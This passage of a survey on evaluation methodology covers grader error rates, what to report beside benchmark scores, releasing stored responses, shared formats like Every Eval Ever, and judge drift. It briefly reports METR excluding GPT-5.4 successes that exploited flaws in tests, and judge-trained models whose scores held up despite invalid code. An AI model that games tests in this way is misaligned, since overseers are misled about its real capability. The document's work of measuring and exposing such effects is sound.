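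The disputed responses also give the researcher 90 mistakes to read, compared with about 15 in a random sample of 300. These mistakes are usually the more valuable result, since a developer can fix a parser only after seeing what it gets wrong. But most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the undisputed responses, where both graders could be making the same mistake, so an audit that skips them can't give an overall error rate. The error rate in the labelled sample can't be used as the overall rate either, because the main grader is wrong on 30% of the labelled responses here and roughly 5% of the whole run.

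### What to report beside the score

Gupta and Joshi end their October 2026 survey with a reporting protocol for studies that train models with automatic graders.

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Name, version, extraction settings, output limit and the share of inputs on which it returns a verdict, with the evaluation grader listed separately |
| Grading errors | False positive and false negative rates on the trained model's own responses, at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random; tests of judges with deliberately misleading responses; the share of invalid responses |
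| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward, the final checkpoint as well as the best one, and variation between seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, comparison runs with random and format-only rewards, benchmarks newer than the model, and a contamination test |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward agrees with the true answer |
| Data and release | Audited reference answers, and the verdicts and code |

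Hasan and Lwowski ask for much less. They want every benchmark to report how often its fallback runs and to publish the score under at least two rules, one that marks unparsed responses wrong and one that picks the closest option. They also want developers to state which part of the response the parser reads and which match it keeps, and to use human labels when the result matters.

With stored responses, a developer can compute the fallback rate and the second score in minutes, without labelling anything. The two scores show how much the result depends on the grader, but not which score is closer to the truth, and the true score may not lie between them. On PMC-VQA, the closest-option rule gave Llama-3.2-11B a lower score than the rule that marks unparsed responses wrong, because it also overrode answers that the parser had read correctly. The survey's error rates measure distance from the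 truth, but they require hundreds of labels, which have to be collected twice because the error rates can change as the model learns.

A fallback rate and a second score take little enough work to report with every published evaluation. The closest-option rule makes no sense for open-ended mathematics, where it would be more natural to pair a strict string grader with an algebraic grader that uses tolerant extraction. Measuring error rates is worth the extra work when two models' scores are close, or when the grader also supplies a training reward.

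The survey's protocol has researchers release verdicts and code but doesn't mention the responses, an omission that is easy to fix. Without the responses, readers have nothing to run the released code on and can't apply a different grader.

### What recent releases contain

Hasan and Lwowski's own release includes nearly everything on the full list. It contains one stored response per question for all eight benchmarks and five models, so readers can try another fallback without a GPU. It also contains the human and judge labels, the labelling tools, and a container (a package with the software the code needs) that repeats the analysis with one command.

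*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, November 2026) shows what happens when some of the records are missing. It repeats an earlier evaluation of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions trained with GRPO, one rewarded for passing tests and the other for satisfying a judge. The original run stored 32 answers from each model to each of 421 Python problems. For the repeat, Fetanat downloaded the released models and generated 128 answers per problem.

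The untrained model produced invalid Python in 0.4% of its answers both times. For the two trained models, the share of invalid answers rose from 0.4% to 63% and 67%, mostly because of a surplus closing bracket. The judge's score, which counted a problem as solved if the judge accepted at least one of 32 answers, fell only from 96.7% to 94.0% for the judge-trained model. A syntax check, which takes almost no compute and needs no tests, revealed the invalid code immediately.

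Fetanat could not find the cause. The trained models' files might have been corrupted, or the software might have loaded them with the wrong chat template or tokenizer. The original run's records didn't identify the exact model files or the serving software. A hash of the weights would have shown whether the files had changed.

The judge's records were better. Fetanat printed the full judge prompt with its hash and reran the judge on 1,280 of the untrained model's new answers, where 1,276 verdicts matched the stored ones. To test whether the stored verdicts belonged to the right answers, Fetanat deliberately paired them with the wrong ones. Moving each verdict to the next answer to the same problem still gave 89% agreement, and taking verdicts from other problems gave 76%. A file with its rows out of order could therefore look mostly correct, so each verdict needs the identifier of its response.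 The original code also stored a failed request to the judge as a rejection, and the recheck found one stored rejection that became an acceptance.

The stored prompts can also explain a low score. The tests in MBPP, one of the two benchmarks in the study, call the model's function by a fixed name, but the prompts don't give that name. When Fetanat added it to the prompts and generated new answers, the share of MBPP problems that the untrained model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%.

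Fetanat advises researchers to save every answer, the text the judge received, the judge's verdict, the settings that produced the answers and a hash of each model file. The study's public release contains the analysis scripts, the judge prompt and summary tables, but not the raw answers or the score of each answer. Fetanat acknowledges that readers therefore can't recompute the results. File size is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the repeat produced 161,664 answers, typically a few hundred characters each, which is tens of megabytes in total.

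A team often can't reconstruct records it didn't save during a project. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026) studied a system that writes presentations for bankers by combining a language model with fixed templates. Their archives don't link each presentation to its code, inputs and logs, so the researchers can't say how much of the text the model wrote.

### Shared formats and how widely people use them

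If every team uses its own format, a reader has to write new code for each release. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched a shared format and public database called *Every Eval Ever*. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes two linked files. The main file describes the run, including who ran it, which model and harness they used, and each score. An optional second file has one line per response, with the prompt, the reference answer, the output, the score, and a required field for how the harness extracted the answer. Neither file has a top-level field for human labels or corrections to the reference answer, but the second has a general metadata field that could hold both.

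Programs convert the logs of HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect (an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute) into this format, but conversion can lose information. When the lm-evaluation-harness log has no numeric score for a response, the converter records a score of zero and marks the response incorrect. For text-generation tasks, the converter keeps only the first response. Researchers who sample many responses per problem should therefore publish the original logs as well.

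Researchers have already used the per-response files to explain score differences that they could not have explained from averages alone. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared individual scores with the official ones. On one benchmark, the official responses from Pythia were all empty and had scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored slightly higher. On another, the two runs had used different questions even though the settings were the same.

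By May 4, 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. These numbers overstate how many evaluators have adopted the format, because about 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website about research papers. More than 98% of entries don't identify the platform that ran the model. If the 31 source formats are weighted equally, only 23% of entries include the temperature and the token limit. Researchers can record these details in a shared format, but the format can't recover details that nobody wrote down.

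The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* gives similar figures on disclosure. It found that 78% of reported results omit at least one set-up detail needed to rerun the test, most often the output length or the sampling settings.

Hugging Face started a simpler scheme, Community Evals, in the same month. It lets a model's page display benchmark scores from a short file. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the file must include the dataset, task and score, while a link to the responses is optional. A "verified" badge means the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own service with Inspect, which makes an invented score harder to post but doesn't mean anyone checked the grader. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to link a Community Evals score to the full record. OpenEval, another repository, organises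 its data by question instead of by run, which suits researchers who want to find faulty questions.

None of these formats is yet common enough for readers to expect it. A team publishing a result in late 2026 can use *Every Eval Ever* for the summary and add its own more detailed records with little downside.

### When a full release is not possible

Publishing responses can spoil a benchmark. If later models train on them, their scores will partly reflect memory. Removing the reference answers doesn't prevent this, because a response marked "correct" reveals the answer. Hashing the answers may not help either. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. A release adds little risk for MATH-500, whose problems and solutions are already public. For a private test, a team can publish the verdicts, grading code and error rates now, and release the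 responses once it retires the questions. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks to reduce the risk that models have trained on them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold details that would undermine an evaluation's validity, which is reasonable as long as the report states what is missing.

Some prompts and responses can't be published because they contain confidential or personal information. Gibert and colleagues built their 17 test presentations from public information about listed or rated companies, which avoids much of the problem but makes the test less like real work. Another option is to give a few outsiders private access. OpenAI lets the evaluators METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning when they need it. This is weaker than a public release because readers have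 to trust the outsiders, but reading the records can change a result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes that had exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Judge models disappear or change. Gibert and colleagues had Claude Sonnet grade the same presentation files twice, five days apart, and the average score fell from 86.8 to 73.8 out of 100. The cause is unknown, because the team couldn't pin the model version in the earlier session and the settings may also have differed. Storing the judge's inputs and raw outputs lets readers recompute both averages, but they can't determine which is closer to an expert's because the study has no human scores. A small set of human-labelled responses partly solves this, because any later judge can grade the same set. If the provider announces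 a retirement date, researchers can also run the old and new judges on the same stored responses and report the difference.

Storage is the smallest of these costs for text. At 5,000 tokens each, 4,000 MATH-500 responses come to 20 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes uncompressed. Generating them again would cost about $300 at $15 per million output tokens, the price Batzner and colleagues assume for a mid-range model. Training produces far more text. With 1,024 responses of that length per step, 500 steps would fill about 10 gigabytes, and the logs of agents that use tools can be larger still. A team that can't publish everything could release every verdict, all the responses on which two graders disagree, and a random sample of the rest. It should also publish the sampling rates, because readers can't estimate the error rate for the whole run without them.
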